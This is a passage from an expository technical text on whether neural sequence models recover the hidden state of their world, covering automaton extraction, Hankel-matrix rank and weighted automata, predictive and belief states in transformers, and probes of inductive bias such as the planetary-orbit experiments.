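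Wording also affects the performance of models that haven't been trained specifically on the task. In the same paper, small pretrained models scored almost perfectly on the easiest level in one format, but close to chance when the same sequences appeared as changes to spreadsheet cells. Both versions use the same automaton, so these models don't track its state independently of the wording.

### Agents that earn a reward

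Allchin examines whether agents trained by trial and error track a hidden automaton. The agent sees a string grow symbol by symbol. At each step it chooses the next symbol with 50 percent probability, and otherwise the symbol is random. It gets a reward only if the automaton ends in an accepting state. Because the automaton is known, Allchin can calculate the best achievable success rate and train a probe to read the current state from the network. The agents are GRU networks, which can represent the states almost perfectly when trained directly to do so.

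The structure of the automaton made a large difference. In a permutation automaton, no symbol leads from two different states to the same state, so the previous state can always be worked out from the current state and the last symbol. A counter of 1s modulo 3 is a permutation automaton. The corridor isn't, because L leads to the reject state from both room 1 and the reject state. Allchin trained agents on 153 new random automata with three to seven states and counted a failure if the probe achieved less than half of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common state. Agents failed on 86 of the 103 permutation automata and on 20 of the 50 others.

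Allchin suggests that random symbols obscure how early choices affect the reward. If the task is to end with an even number of 1s, a single random symbol makes both outcomes equally likely, so the reward gives no information about the agent's earlier choices. This explanation is tentative because the proof behind it assumes that the agent's later choices don't respond to the symbols it sees.

The random automata weren't minimized, so the probe may have had to separate states that no continuation distinguishes. As a check, Allchin merged states that had the same value and the same best choices at every number of remaining steps. No result changed between success and failure.

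In only 2 of the 106 cases where the state could not be read, the agent still reached at least 85 percent of the best possible success rate. On a task where the string had to end in 1000, the probe read the state well, but the agent earned only 41 percent of the best possible reward. Reward is therefore not a reliable guide to whether the network holds the state.

### Small automata and missing ones

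If a small automaton matches a network, researchers can check the automaton against the world instead, for sequences of every length. But the match may not hold beyond the sequences tested. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, reduce that risk by choosing a network that is easy to convert into an automaton. They train small recurrent controllers that read and write symbols on a grid, as a pupil does when adding on paper. In one version, each pair of state and symbol has a set of probabilities for the next state, and keeping only the most probable next state gives a finite controller. They proved that extracted controllers add and multiply binary numbers of any length exactly. Extending the proof to the networks themselves requires further assumptions, which they support with experiments. Even a perfect match shows only how a network behaves, not whether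 it steps through the states or combines transition tables in pairs.

The search may fail to find a small automaton because the network has learned a language that isn't regular. For example, if the network handled parentheses correctly at every depth, L* would keep proposing larger automata forever. The network may also be nearly right but make scattered mistakes, each of which can require many extra states, as the secret walk of the locked corridor does. So failing to find a small automaton doesn't show that the network makes frequent mistakes, or that its activations don't contain the state.

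The amount of computation L* needs makes this worse. Weiss and colleagues trained LSTM networks on languages with ten-state minimal automata and ten-symbol alphabets, and the smallest of these networks reached only 74 percent accuracy. After 50 seconds of extraction, the automata for these networks had an average of 116 states, and after 1,000 seconds they had 810. Their agreement with the networks on words of length ten rose only from 84 to 89 percent. L* spent most of the time filling in its table, so a faster learner such as TTT might get further.

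For the network that accepted "25.net", L* proposed an automaton with 134 states after about three minutes. The intended address format needs only 13, and the proposed automaton classified the training strings little better than chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small DFA could represent what this network had learned. The extraction failed, but the errors it found in the network are real, because each one is a string that the network itself misclassified.

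## Predictive states and the rank of the Hankel matrix

So far, a continuation has been either valid or invalid. But a sequence model gives each next token a probability, and two histories can allow the same continuations with different probabilities. Suppose one bent coin lands heads (H) 90 percent of the time and another lands heads 10 percent of the time. Someone picks one of the coins with equal probability and tosses it repeatedly. An observer sees only the results.

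Every string of heads and tails is possible, so the Nerode relation puts all histories in one class. The history still affects the probability of the next toss, because it is evidence about which coin is in use. The chance of heads is 0.5 at the start, 0.82 after H and about 0.89 after HH. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of the heads-prone coin by 9, and each tail divides them by 9, so after h heads and t tails the odds are 9^(h − t) to 1. Two histories have the same predictive state, meaning the same probabilities for all future sequences, exactly when they have the same difference h − t. There are infinitely many predictive states, one for each integer.

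A test of validity can't detect any of this. Consider a model that ignores the history and always predicts 0.5. Both this model and an ideal predictor give every token a probability of at least 0.1, so at an acceptance threshold of 0.01 both accept every sequence and agree perfectly with the world. But this model's loss is one bit per toss, while the ideal predictor's average loss approaches 0.47 bits.

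A higher threshold creates distinctions that don't match the predictive states. The ideal predictor gives T a probability of 0.18 after H and 0.11 after HH, so a threshold of 0.15 accepts T after H and rejects it after HH. This threshold treats all leads of two or more heads as the same, although their predictive states differ.

### From a table of verdicts to a table of probabilities

Let f assign a number to every sequence. Its Hankel matrix has a row for every history u and a column for every continuation v, with f(uv) as the entry in row u and column v. If f is 1 for valid sequences and 0 for invalid ones, two histories have the same row exactly when they are Nerode-equivalent, so the distinct rows correspond to the Nerode classes. The observation table of L* is a finite submatrix of this matrix.

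For the coin, let f(w) be the probability that the tosses begin with w. Part of the matrix looks like this:

| History | (empty) | H | T | HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| H | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.365 |
| T | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.045 |
| HT | 0.09 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.0369 |
| HH | 0.41 | 0.365 | 0.045 | 0.3281 |

The row for HT is 0.09 times the row for the empty history. Dividing a row by its first entry turns it into the probabilities of the continuations given the history. Two histories therefore share a predictive state when their rows are proportional, even if the rows aren't equal.

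The rank of a matrix is the largest number of rows of which none is a weighted sum of the others. In the coin's matrix, the row for HH equals the row for H minus 0.09 times the row for the empty history, and every other row is also a weighted sum of these two. The reason is that each entry is an average over the two coins. If a(w) and b(w) are the probabilities of w under each coin, then

f(uv) = ½ a(u)a(v) + ½ b(u)b(v).

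Each row is thus a mixture of two fixed rows, one listing a(v) and the other b(v), so the rank is 2 even though there are infinitely many predictive states.

In a matrix of zeros and ones, the rank limits the number of classes. If the rank is r, some r columns determine all the others, so two rows that agree on those columns agree everywhere. Each column has only two possible values, so there are at most 2^r different rows. The five-room corridor has six classes but rank 5, because the row of the reject state is all zeros and doesn't add to the rank. This argument gives no limit for the coin, because probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1.

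### Finite rank means a finite weighted automaton

A weighted automaton with n states consists of a row α of n starting weights, an n-by-n matrix A for each symbol, and a column ω of n final weights. *Local Loss Optimization in Operator Models* (2012) uses this framework because it covers several kinds of model, including hidden Markov models, in which a hidden state changes at random and emits symbols. The value of a sequence is the product

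f(a₁a₂…a_k) = α A(a₁) A(a₂) ⋯ A(a_k) ω.

The weights can be any real numbers, including negative ones. A DFA is the special case in which α marks the start state with a 1, ω marks the accepting states, and every row of every matrix contains a single 1.

A weighted automaton can compute f if and only if the Hankel matrix of f has finite rank, and the number of states in the smallest such automaton equals that rank. *Feasability of Learning Weighted Automata on a Semiring* (2023) attributes both results to Fliess (1974). *Hankel Matrices for Weighted Visibly Pushdown Automata* (2015) attributes the first to Carlyle and Paz (1971), and *A Maximum Matching Algorithm for Basis Selection in Spectral Learning* (2017) also credits Schützenberger (1961).

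If A(u) is the product of the matrices for the symbols in u, then an automaton with n states gives f(uv) = (α A(u)) (A(v) ω). The first factor is a vector of n numbers that depends only on the history u, and the second is a vector of n numbers that depends only on the continuation v. Every row of the Hankel matrix is therefore a weighted sum of n fixed rows, so the rank is at most n.

For the other direction, suppose the rank is n and choose n histories u₁, …, uₙ whose rows generate all the rest. The construction resembles the one for the minimal automaton:

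1. Write the row of the empty history as a weighted sum of the chosen rows. The weights form α.
2. For each symbol a, do the same for the row of each history uᵢa. The weights form row i of A(a).
3. Let entry i of ω be f(uᵢ).

Suppose the row of a history w is a weighted sum of the chosen rows, with weights c₁, …, cₙ. The entry of wa under v equals the entry of w under av, so the row of wa is the sum of the rows of u₁a, …, uₙa with the same weights. Multiplying the weights by A(a) expresses this sum in terms of the chosen rows. The weights therefore stay correct after every symbol, and ω turns the final weights into f(w).

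For the coin, we can choose the empty history and H. Then α is (1, 0) and ω is (1, 0.5). A(H) has the rows (0, 1) and (−0.09, 1), and A(T) has the rows (1, −1) and (0.09, 0). The probability of HT is αA(H)A(T)ω. Multiplying α by A(H) gives (0, 1), multiplying that by A(T) gives (0.09, 0), and multiplying that by ω gives 0.09.

A more natural automaton, also with two states, uses the two coins as its states, with starting weights of ½ each, and gives the same probabilities. A minimal DFA is unique up to the names of its states, but a minimal weighted automaton is unique only up to a change of coordinates, which can mix the states together. So even knowing every probability exactly doesn't identify "the heads-prone coin" as a state.

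### State as a set of predictions

In 2001, Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh proposed describing a system's state by predictions of what would be observed in it. Singh, James and Rudary derive this idea from a matrix of conditional probabilities of continuations in *Predictive State Representations* (2012, first presented in 2004). The matrix has the same rank as the Hankel matrix, since dividing a row by a nonzero number doesn't change the rank. They call this rank the linear dimension of the system.

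Their theory also covers systems in which someone acts. A test is then a sequence of actions and observations, and its prediction is the probability of those observations if the person takes those actions. If the rank is k, the columns of some k tests, called core tests, generate all the other columns. The predictions for the core tests serve as the state. The prediction for any other test is a weighted sum of the core predictions, with weights that don't depend on the history.

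After a history h, an action a and an observation o, the new prediction for a core test q is

p(q | hao) = p(aoq | h) / p(ao | h).

Both the numerator and the denominator are predictions for tests after the old history, so the old core predictions determine them.

The coin has no actions, and H and T can serve as core tests. Let x be the current probability of heads. The chance of two heads in a row is then x − 0.09, because either coin gives heads followed by tails with probability 0.09. The chance of tails followed by heads is also 0.09, whatever the history. The new probability of heads is therefore

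(x − 0.09)/x after a head, and 0.09/(1 − x) after a tail.

x starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.82 after one head and 0.89 after a second. If a tail follows the first head instead, x returns to 0.5. The observer needs no belief about which coin is in use.

Singh and colleagues compare this representation with two older ones. A Markov model of order n predicts from the last n symbols, so it has finitely many different rows. No such model fits the coin, where the prediction after ten heads changes if a hundred tails came before them. A model with k hidden states gives a matrix of rank at most k, because each row is an average of k fixed rows, weighted by the observer's beliefs. The converse is false, since Herbert Jaeger constructed a system of rank 3 that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can reproduce. Singh and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the negative weights that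 predictive state representations allow and hidden-state models don't.

Jaeger's observable operator models, from 1997, represent each symbol by a matrix that updates a state vector. In the version suited to learning, the vector's entries are the probabilities of groups of tests of one fixed length, and they add up to 1. For systems without actions, these models have the same power as predictive state representations. With actions, they can fail because all the tests must use the same action sequence. Singh and colleagues give an example with three situations, in which action a can't distinguish the second from the third and action b can't distinguish the first from the third. The system returns to its start after either action, so longer tests don't help, and the state has to include predictions for both actions.

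Rank can also overstate how much a system must store. Singh and colleagues describe a ring of k bits with only one bit visible. The user can rotate the ring in either direction or flip the visible bit. A linear representation needs 2^k core tests, but k + 1 are enough if the other predictions can be nonlinear functions of the core predictions.

### Estimating the automaton and checking it

*Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) divides learning into finding core tests and finding the weights. Spectral learning handles both with linear algebra, using a finite block of the Hankel matrix:

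1. Estimate f(uv) from the sample for a chosen set of histories and continuations. For each symbol a, also estimate f(uav).
2. Factor the first block into a tall matrix Q with n columns and a wide matrix R with n rows, so that QR approximates the block as closely as possible.
3. For each symbol, find the matrix A(a) for which Q A(a) R best matches the second block.
4. Obtain α and ω from the row of the empty history and the column of the empty continuation.

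With exact probabilities, the method recovers an automaton for f if the block has the same rank as the full matrix. *Neural Network Based Nonlinear Weighted Finite Automata* (2017) calls the histories and continuations of such a block a complete basis. For the coin, the empty sequence and H are enough as both histories and continuations. With estimated probabilities, random errors usually give the block full rank, so the learner has to separate out the noise and keep only n dimensions. The procedure does not force the estimated automaton to output proper probabilities, so some of its values can be negative.

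According to *Dimension-free Concentration Bounds on Hankel Matrices for Spectral Learning* (2013), the error in an estimated Hankel matrix depends little on the matrix's size, so only computing resources limit how much of the sample a learner should use. Like Gold's learner, a spectral learner sees only sequences that occur, but it also knows how often they occur. If the sequences are independent draws, the absence of a sequence that should be common under a model is evidence against that model. In Gold's setting, an adversary chooses the order of the sequences, so a missing sequence is not such evidence.

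Two weighted automata with different matrices can compute the same function. In 1992, Wen-Guey Tzeng published an efficient way to check whether two probabilistic automata do. If the automata have n₁ and n₂ states, running both on a sequence gives a combined list of n₁ + n₂ weights. The method goes through sequences from shortest to longest and keeps one only if its list is not a weighted sum of the lists for sequences already kept. It extends only the kept sequences, of which there can be at most n₁ + n₂. Automata that agree on all the kept sequences agree on every sequence, and any two that differ do so on some sequence of at most n₁ + n₂ − 1 symbols.

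The coin's automaton has two states, and a model that always guesses 0.5 needs one. The two assign the same probabilities to sequences of length 0 and 1, but the coin's automaton gives HH probability 0.41 and the model gives it 0.25, so the shortest sequence that distinguishes them has the maximum length of two. Applying the test to a neural network would first require extracting an automaton from it. Trained networks also never match the right probabilities exactly, so a useful comparison has to measure the size of the difference instead of testing for equality.

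### Causal states and beliefs

Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that grew out of the study of chaotic systems, groups histories in the same way. A causal state is a set of histories that share the same probability distribution over futures, and the automaton built from these states is called the ε-machine. Physicists usually apply the idea to histories that extend infinitely far back. An infinite history of tosses would identify the coin, but an observer who has seen only a few tosses can only assign a probability to each possibility.

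*Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts* (2025) calls such a distribution a mixed state, the observer's best guess about the causal state after a given sequence. A process can have finitely many mixed states or, like the coin, infinitely many. When the distribution is over the hidden states of a model that generates the data, researchers also call it a belief state. Bayes' rule updates the belief state after each token, so an ideal predictor may have to distinguish infinitely many belief states even when the world has only a few hidden states.

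### Beliefs inside transformers

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) looked for these beliefs in networks trained only to predict the next token. The residual stream is the list of activations that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. One of the worlds it studies, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about Mess3 is three probabilities, one for each hidden state, that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The beliefs that arise from all possible histories form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

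The transformer had four layers, each with 64 activations per position. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the last layer's activations to the correct beliefs, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal, which emerged gradually during training. The fractal also appeared when they fitted the map on 20 percent of the data and applied it to the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which history, the map sent all the activations to the center of the triangle, so the fractal wasn't an artifact of fitting many dimensions to a chosen shape.

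In Mess3, the distances between beliefs closely match the distances between next-token predictions, so the fractal could reflect those predictions alone. An experiment with a second world rules this out. That world repeatedly emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle can have 36 beliefs, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit, just as rooms 2, 3 and 4 of the corridor allow the same next moves. The distances between beliefs explained 95 percent of the variation in the distances between the network's representations, compared with 31 percent for the distances between next-token predictions.

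For this world, Shai and colleagues found the beliefs only when they combined the activations of all layers. A distinction that doesn't affect the next token can disappear before the last layer, so a probe of that layer alone can miss it.

Training on the next token can produce such distinctions because they affect later tokens. The earlier argument that a recurrent network must store them doesn't carry over directly to transformers, and it doesn't require a linear layout. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Good prediction therefore doesn't guarantee the linear layout they found in trained networks. They also didn't edit the activations, so their experiments don't show that the network uses the beliefs.

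### How attention approximates Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule updates a belief one token at a time, whereas attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, processes all earlier tokens in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) shows that in a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3, attention starts from the belief an observer would have without any history and adds a separate correction for each earlier token. Each correction is the change in belief that the token alone would justify, and it shrinks exponentially with distance. The resulting beliefs form a fractal that differs from the one Bayes' rule produces. The next part of the layer, which processes each position separately, turns this fractal into a close match for the correct one.

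The coin shows why the intermediate result can differ from the belief and still be useful. A single head raises the probability of the heads-prone coin from 0.5 to 0.9, a correction of 0.4. After two heads, adding 0.4 twice to 0.5 gives 1.3, which can't be a probability. But the sum determines the number of heads minus the number of tails, and a nonlinear function of that difference gives the correct value, 81/82.

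### Rank or hidden states?

In Mess3, the rank equals the number of hidden states, so experiments on it can't show which of the two the networks follow. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained networks on two processes that no finite-state hidden Markov model can generate. They call the first "quantum" because a single quantum bit could generate it, and the second "post-quantum" because no finite quantum system could. Both processes produce ordinary strings of tokens and have linear models with only a few dimensions, which are closely related to weighted automata.

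Transformers and LSTM networks represented the states of these small linear models. For pairs of histories, Riechers and colleagues compared the angles between states in the mapped activations with the angles in the correct model. The R² was 0.99 to 1.00, compared with 0.36 to 0.56 for an approximation by a Markov model of order 3. So the networks follow the minimal linear model even where its states are not probability distributions over hidden states. They still can't compute anything an ordinary computer can't, since their activations are finite-precision numbers. A hidden-state model with enough states can also approximate either process, although none matches it exactly.

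Even a state vector with only as many dimensions as the rank can be too large to store. Shai, Marzen and colleagues pointed out that each board in a game like chess determines the probabilities of future moves, so the belief states correspond to boards. This holds for random legal play but not for human games. There are far more boards than a network has activations, so the network has to compress them.

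In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five small processes in parallel, each with a three-dimensional state, and merged their outputs into a single token from a vocabulary of 432. Ranks multiply when independent processes run in parallel, so a joint linear model has 3^5 = 243 dimensions, of which 242 can vary. But beliefs about the five processes stay independent, so a network can store them separately in 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions.

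After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the transformer's 120 activations per position. The joint form would have needed 135 dimensions to account for the same share. Larger networks with 480 activations, enough for all 242 dimensions of the joint form, also tended to use the compact form. The five parts occupied nearly separate directions.

Storing the parts separately loses information when the beliefs about them become linked. Shai and colleagues linked them by sometimes replacing a token with a random one. The observer doesn't know which tokens are genuine, and this uncertainty affects the beliefs about all five processes at once. Within a few hundred training steps, the networks again compressed their activations to about ten dimensions. At low noise they kept about ten, and at higher noise they later added dimensions that improved their predictions.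 A network can therefore predict nearly correctly while its representation leaves out real connections between parts of its world.

In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) extended this to two agents that respond to each other's outputs. If an observer's beliefs about the two agents are independent at the start, they stay independent, because the tokens show everything that passes between the agents. If the tokens record only a coarser summary, the beliefs can become dependent. Linear probes recovered the beliefs about each agent with an R² of at least 0.992.

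Ehrlich and colleagues also tested whether the network uses these beliefs. They replaced the stored belief about one agent with the belief from a different sequence, and compared the network's next-token probabilities with those that Bayes' rule gives for the new combination. The error was about 98 percent smaller than it would have been if the edit had had no effect. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, but the edit didn't work for every process they tried.

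### Agents with limited memory and time

A predictive state covers every possible future, but an agent with little time or memory can't test them all, just as short walks can't tell apart the middle rooms of a very long corridor. The preprint *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (Nixon, 2026) adapts the theorem to such agents.

The agent is a controller with at most m internal states. It alternately acts and receives an observation for T steps. A history is the sequence of observations so far. Given a family of controllers, two histories of the same length are equivalent if all remaining observations have the same probabilities after both, under every controller in the family. As with the Nerode relation, adding the same observation to two equivalent histories leaves them equivalent. Nixon proves that merging equivalent histories gives a smaller process with the same observation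 probabilities under every controller in the family. This process has the fewest possible classes of histories and is unique up to the names of its states. Adding controllers to the family can only split classes further.

The family of controllers must therefore be chosen carefully. In one of Nixon's examples, each controller has a single internal state, so its rule can't change with the time step. Controllers that always choose A or always choose B can't separate a certain pair of histories, but one that picks at random can, because it sometimes mixes the two actions. If controllers may change their rule with the time step, random choices add nothing, because a fixed plan can separate any two histories that a random controller can.

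Nixon counted classes for Tiger, a standard problem in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Listening gives an unreliable hint, and the agent may open a door. These controllers have one internal state:

| Steps | Histories | Classes, same action throughout | Classes, action may vary with time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 31 | 11 | 16 |
| 6 | 127 | 22 | 64 |
| 10 | 2,047 | 56 | 1,024 |

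Like the coin's observer, an agent that always listens needs only the difference between the numbers of left and right hints. That gives one class for the empty history, two for histories of one observation, and so on up to ten for histories of nine. All full-length histories form one more class, because nothing remains to observe after them. The total is 56, as in the table. Agents that can vary their actions separate all histories except those of full length, probably because opening a door halfway through makes earlier hints irrelevant, so the order of the hints matters.

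The merged process preserves the value of any goal that depends only on actions and observations. For goals that depend on the hidden state, such as avoiding the tiger, Nixon proves only a limit on the error, and for Tiger's usual rewards that limit is too loose to be useful. His method takes time exponential in the number of steps, and whether a faster method exists is an open question. For Tiger with ten steps, finding the best plan took about one second on the original problem and about 20 minutes on the merged one.

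## Testing a model by the new tasks it can learn

In the tests so far, a model continues sequences, which is the task its developers trained it for. But people often retrain a network for another task. For example, they might teach a network trained on Othello games to judge which player is ahead. The answer depends only on the board, so a network that has recovered the board should need few examples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) built a test on this idea in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They call it an inductive bias probe, although it works differently from the probes that read activations.

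Many rules fit any small set of examples, so a learner has to favor some over others when it predicts the answers for new cases. This preference is its inductive bias. A network that has recovered the state of its world should favor rules that depend only on the state.

### Random labels for states

For a world with finitely many states, the test goes as follows:

1. Give each state a label, 0 or 1, at random.
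2. Take 100 histories and mark each with the label of the state it leads to.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these examples, which means continuing its training briefly with the labels as the new target.
4. Record the labels that the copy predicts for other histories.
5. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

Let D be one of the labeled datasets, m_D(x) the label that the copy trained on D predicts for the history x, and φ(x) the state that x leads to. The two scores are

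R-IB = P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given φ(x) = φ(x′) ),

D-IB = 1 − P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ).

R-IB measures whether predictions agree for histories that lead to the same state, and D-IB measures whether they differ for histories that lead to different states. Two different states get the same random label half the time, so even a perfect learner has a D-IB of about 0.5. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A copy that predicts the same label for every history scores 1 on R-IB and 0 on D-IB, while one that guesses at random for each history scores 0 on R-IB and 1 on D-IB.

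R-IB corresponds to the compression test, but it compares the retrained copies' answers to a new question instead of the continuations the model accepts. D-IB corresponds to the distinction test, but it doesn't require the tester to compute a boundary or choose an acceptance threshold. Both scores are also less strict than the compression test because they average over single predictions.

Because the tester defines the states, D-IB can require a network to distinguish states that no sequence tells apart. In the corridor with the lamp, a tester might count "room 4, lamp on" and "room 4, lamp off" as two states. A network would then lose points for treating them alike, even though no walk contains information about the lamp. The scores can also differ between two networks that answer every sequence identically, because fine-tuning starts from the networks' weights, which may differ.

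### A corridor with two to five positions

Vafa and colleagues ran the test on corridors of two to five positions. The walker starts at the left end, and a third move, "stay", is valid everywhere. They trained five kinds of network on 10 million tokens of random valid walks: a simple recurrent network (RNN), an LSTM, a transformer, and Mamba and Mamba-2, which also update a memory at each token. With five positions, every network's top prediction was legal 100 percent of the time. The table compares these networks with untrained ones, which started from random weights when learning the labels.

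| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, trained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Transformer | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Mamba | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

Training on walks raised R-IB for every network, so some knowledge of the position does carry over. Still, a learner that knew the position would need only one labeled example for each of the five, and these copies had 100 examples. The scores were high for two positions and fell as the corridor grew, with the transformer consistently the weakest. (In Othello, the networks also scored well below 1, although at least 99 percent of their top moves were legal.)

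### Grouping states by their legal next moves

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks group states that allow the same next moves. In a corridor with two or three positions, the legal moves identify the position. With five, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow every move. The researchers therefore computed D-IB separately for pairs of positions with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones:

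| Network | Same legal moves | Different legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| LSTM | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Transformer | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Mamba | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

Every network is worse at separating positions that have the same legal moves. Next-token training could produce this pattern because it rewards only the right probabilities for the next token, and in random walks those probabilities are identical at positions 2, 3 and 4. The network must distinguish these positions to predict later moves, but a transformer can recompute the difference from the history when needed. The last layer's activations, from which fine-tuning learns the new labels, may therefore be nearly the same for all three. This is compatible with the earlier proof that correct next tokens after every valid history imply full agreement. That proof covers only the network's outputs, not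 how easily new labels can be learned from its activations.

The network only tends to group positions by their legal moves. If it went by legal moves alone, it would score 0 in the first column, where the lowest score is 0.63. Distance could also explain part of the gap. Positions 2, 3 and 4 are close together, while the pairs with different legal moves include the two ends of the corridor, so a network that confuses nearby positions would show a similar gap. The explanation by legal moves is more plausible because Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, where boards with the same legal moves aren't neighbors in this sense.

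### A planet's path and the force behind it

For the largest experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, with one token per bin, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token. The data contained 20 billion tokens.

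The transformer predicted the orbits very well. Its predicted positions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect, but a high R² is weak evidence here because planets move little between observations. Calculated from the errors that Vafa and colleagues report, a rule that repeats the last position would have an R² of at least 0.998. The stronger evidence is that the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that rule's when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting 100 steps ahead.

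The state here is a list of numbers giving the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues generated 100 small datasets whose outputs were linear functions of this state and fine-tuned a copy of the transformer on each. For comparison, they fitted an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state. Unlike the oracle, the transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

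They then asked for one specific quantity, the force between planet and sun. Newton's law makes it proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance. After fine-tuning the transformer to predict the size of the force, they ran a symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of its predictions:

| Sample | Formula found for the force |
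|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Every formula is wrong, and three don't contain the distance. The same search works when the predictions are good. It found Newton's law in all five samples when an oracle supplied the predictions by copying forces from the most similar known states.

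Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample, but all five samples come from a single fine-tuned network. A search for formulas can return almost anything when the predictions fit no simple law, so the table is better evidence that the network did not learn Newton's law than that it learned five other laws.

The force also depends on the planet's mass, which has almost no effect on its orbit when the sun is far heavier and the simulation ignores the pull between planets. Like the lamp, the mass leaves almost no trace in the sequences. Vafa and colleagues gave the network two force values from each test system, enough in principle to work out the constant part, m₁m₂. They also trained a second transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose orbits do reveal both masses. That network's formula, m₁/exp(r), was also wrong, so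 the hidden masses can't be the whole explanation.

### Kepler's answer and Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the transformer received its data. Each of the 7,000 intervals starts with a random vector, so the vectors for neighboring positions are unrelated until training connects them. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear map from these vectors to the true coordinates reached an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that a network without a good representation of space can't compute distances, let alone forces. This claim is too strong, because the network predicts positions precisely and so must use them in some form, perhaps a nonlinear one.

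Their second explanation is more interesting. For small time steps, Newton's equation gives approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − Δt² · GM · r(t)/|r(t)|³,

where r is the planet's position relative to the sun, M is the sun's mass and G is the gravitational constant. Two recent positions and the force are enough to predict the next position. But a network that sees many earlier positions can also do what Kepler did, which is to fit an ellipse and continue along it.

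Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on simpler orbits, with continuous coordinates and a fixed sun, and varied how many positions the networks could see. They then fitted linear probes for the force and for the shape of the ellipse:

| Positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The networks that saw more positions also predicted orbits better, so better prediction went with a less accurate reading of the force.

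Kepler's and Newton's descriptions agree on every orbit in this world, so no test on orbits can distinguish them. They also contain the same information about the state. If the sun's mass is known, position and velocity determine the ellipse and the planet's place on it, and vice versa. A Keplerian network has therefore recovered the state, but in coordinates that make forces hard to learn. This change of coordinates doesn't affect R-IB and D-IB, which depend only on whether two states are the same. It can affect scores on the orbit version of the test, because the datasets there are linear functions of Newton's variables. A poor score on that version may mean that a network represents the state in another form.

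Liu and colleagues measured only what linear probes can read from their networks and didn't fine-tune the networks on forces. Their results therefore don't show that a network with two visible positions would pass the test that the large transformer failed.

### Does fine-tuning damage what it measures?

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a later failure might come from the retraining rather than the original network. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *The Observer Effect in World Models*. They propose leaving the weights unchanged and fitting one linear map from the network's activations to the physical quantity. The map must be the same at every time step and work on systems outside the training range.

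When they repeated the orbit experiment in this way, the inverse-square law was readable with correlations above 0.90, but after fine-tuning the correlation could drop to about 0.05. Fine-tuning changed the deeper layers the most, and it reduced the error by discarding speed and distance and relying on constants such as mass. This is consistent with the three formulas above that contain only a mass.

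Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more than it had before the test. For a simulated supernova that the networks had predicted badly, they could still estimate the internal energy after full fine-tuning, with an average error of about 18 percent, although the margin of error was just as large. Internò and colleagues interpret this as a case where fine-tuning taught the network what the test was supposed to find already in it.

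A probe may be able to read the force from a transformer's activations even if the network doesn't use it to make predictions. The two results are compatible if the activations contain the force but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't use it. The test by Vafa and colleagues is more relevant to someone who plans to fine-tune a network for a new task, while the frozen activations are more relevant to someone who wants to know what next-token training has produced.

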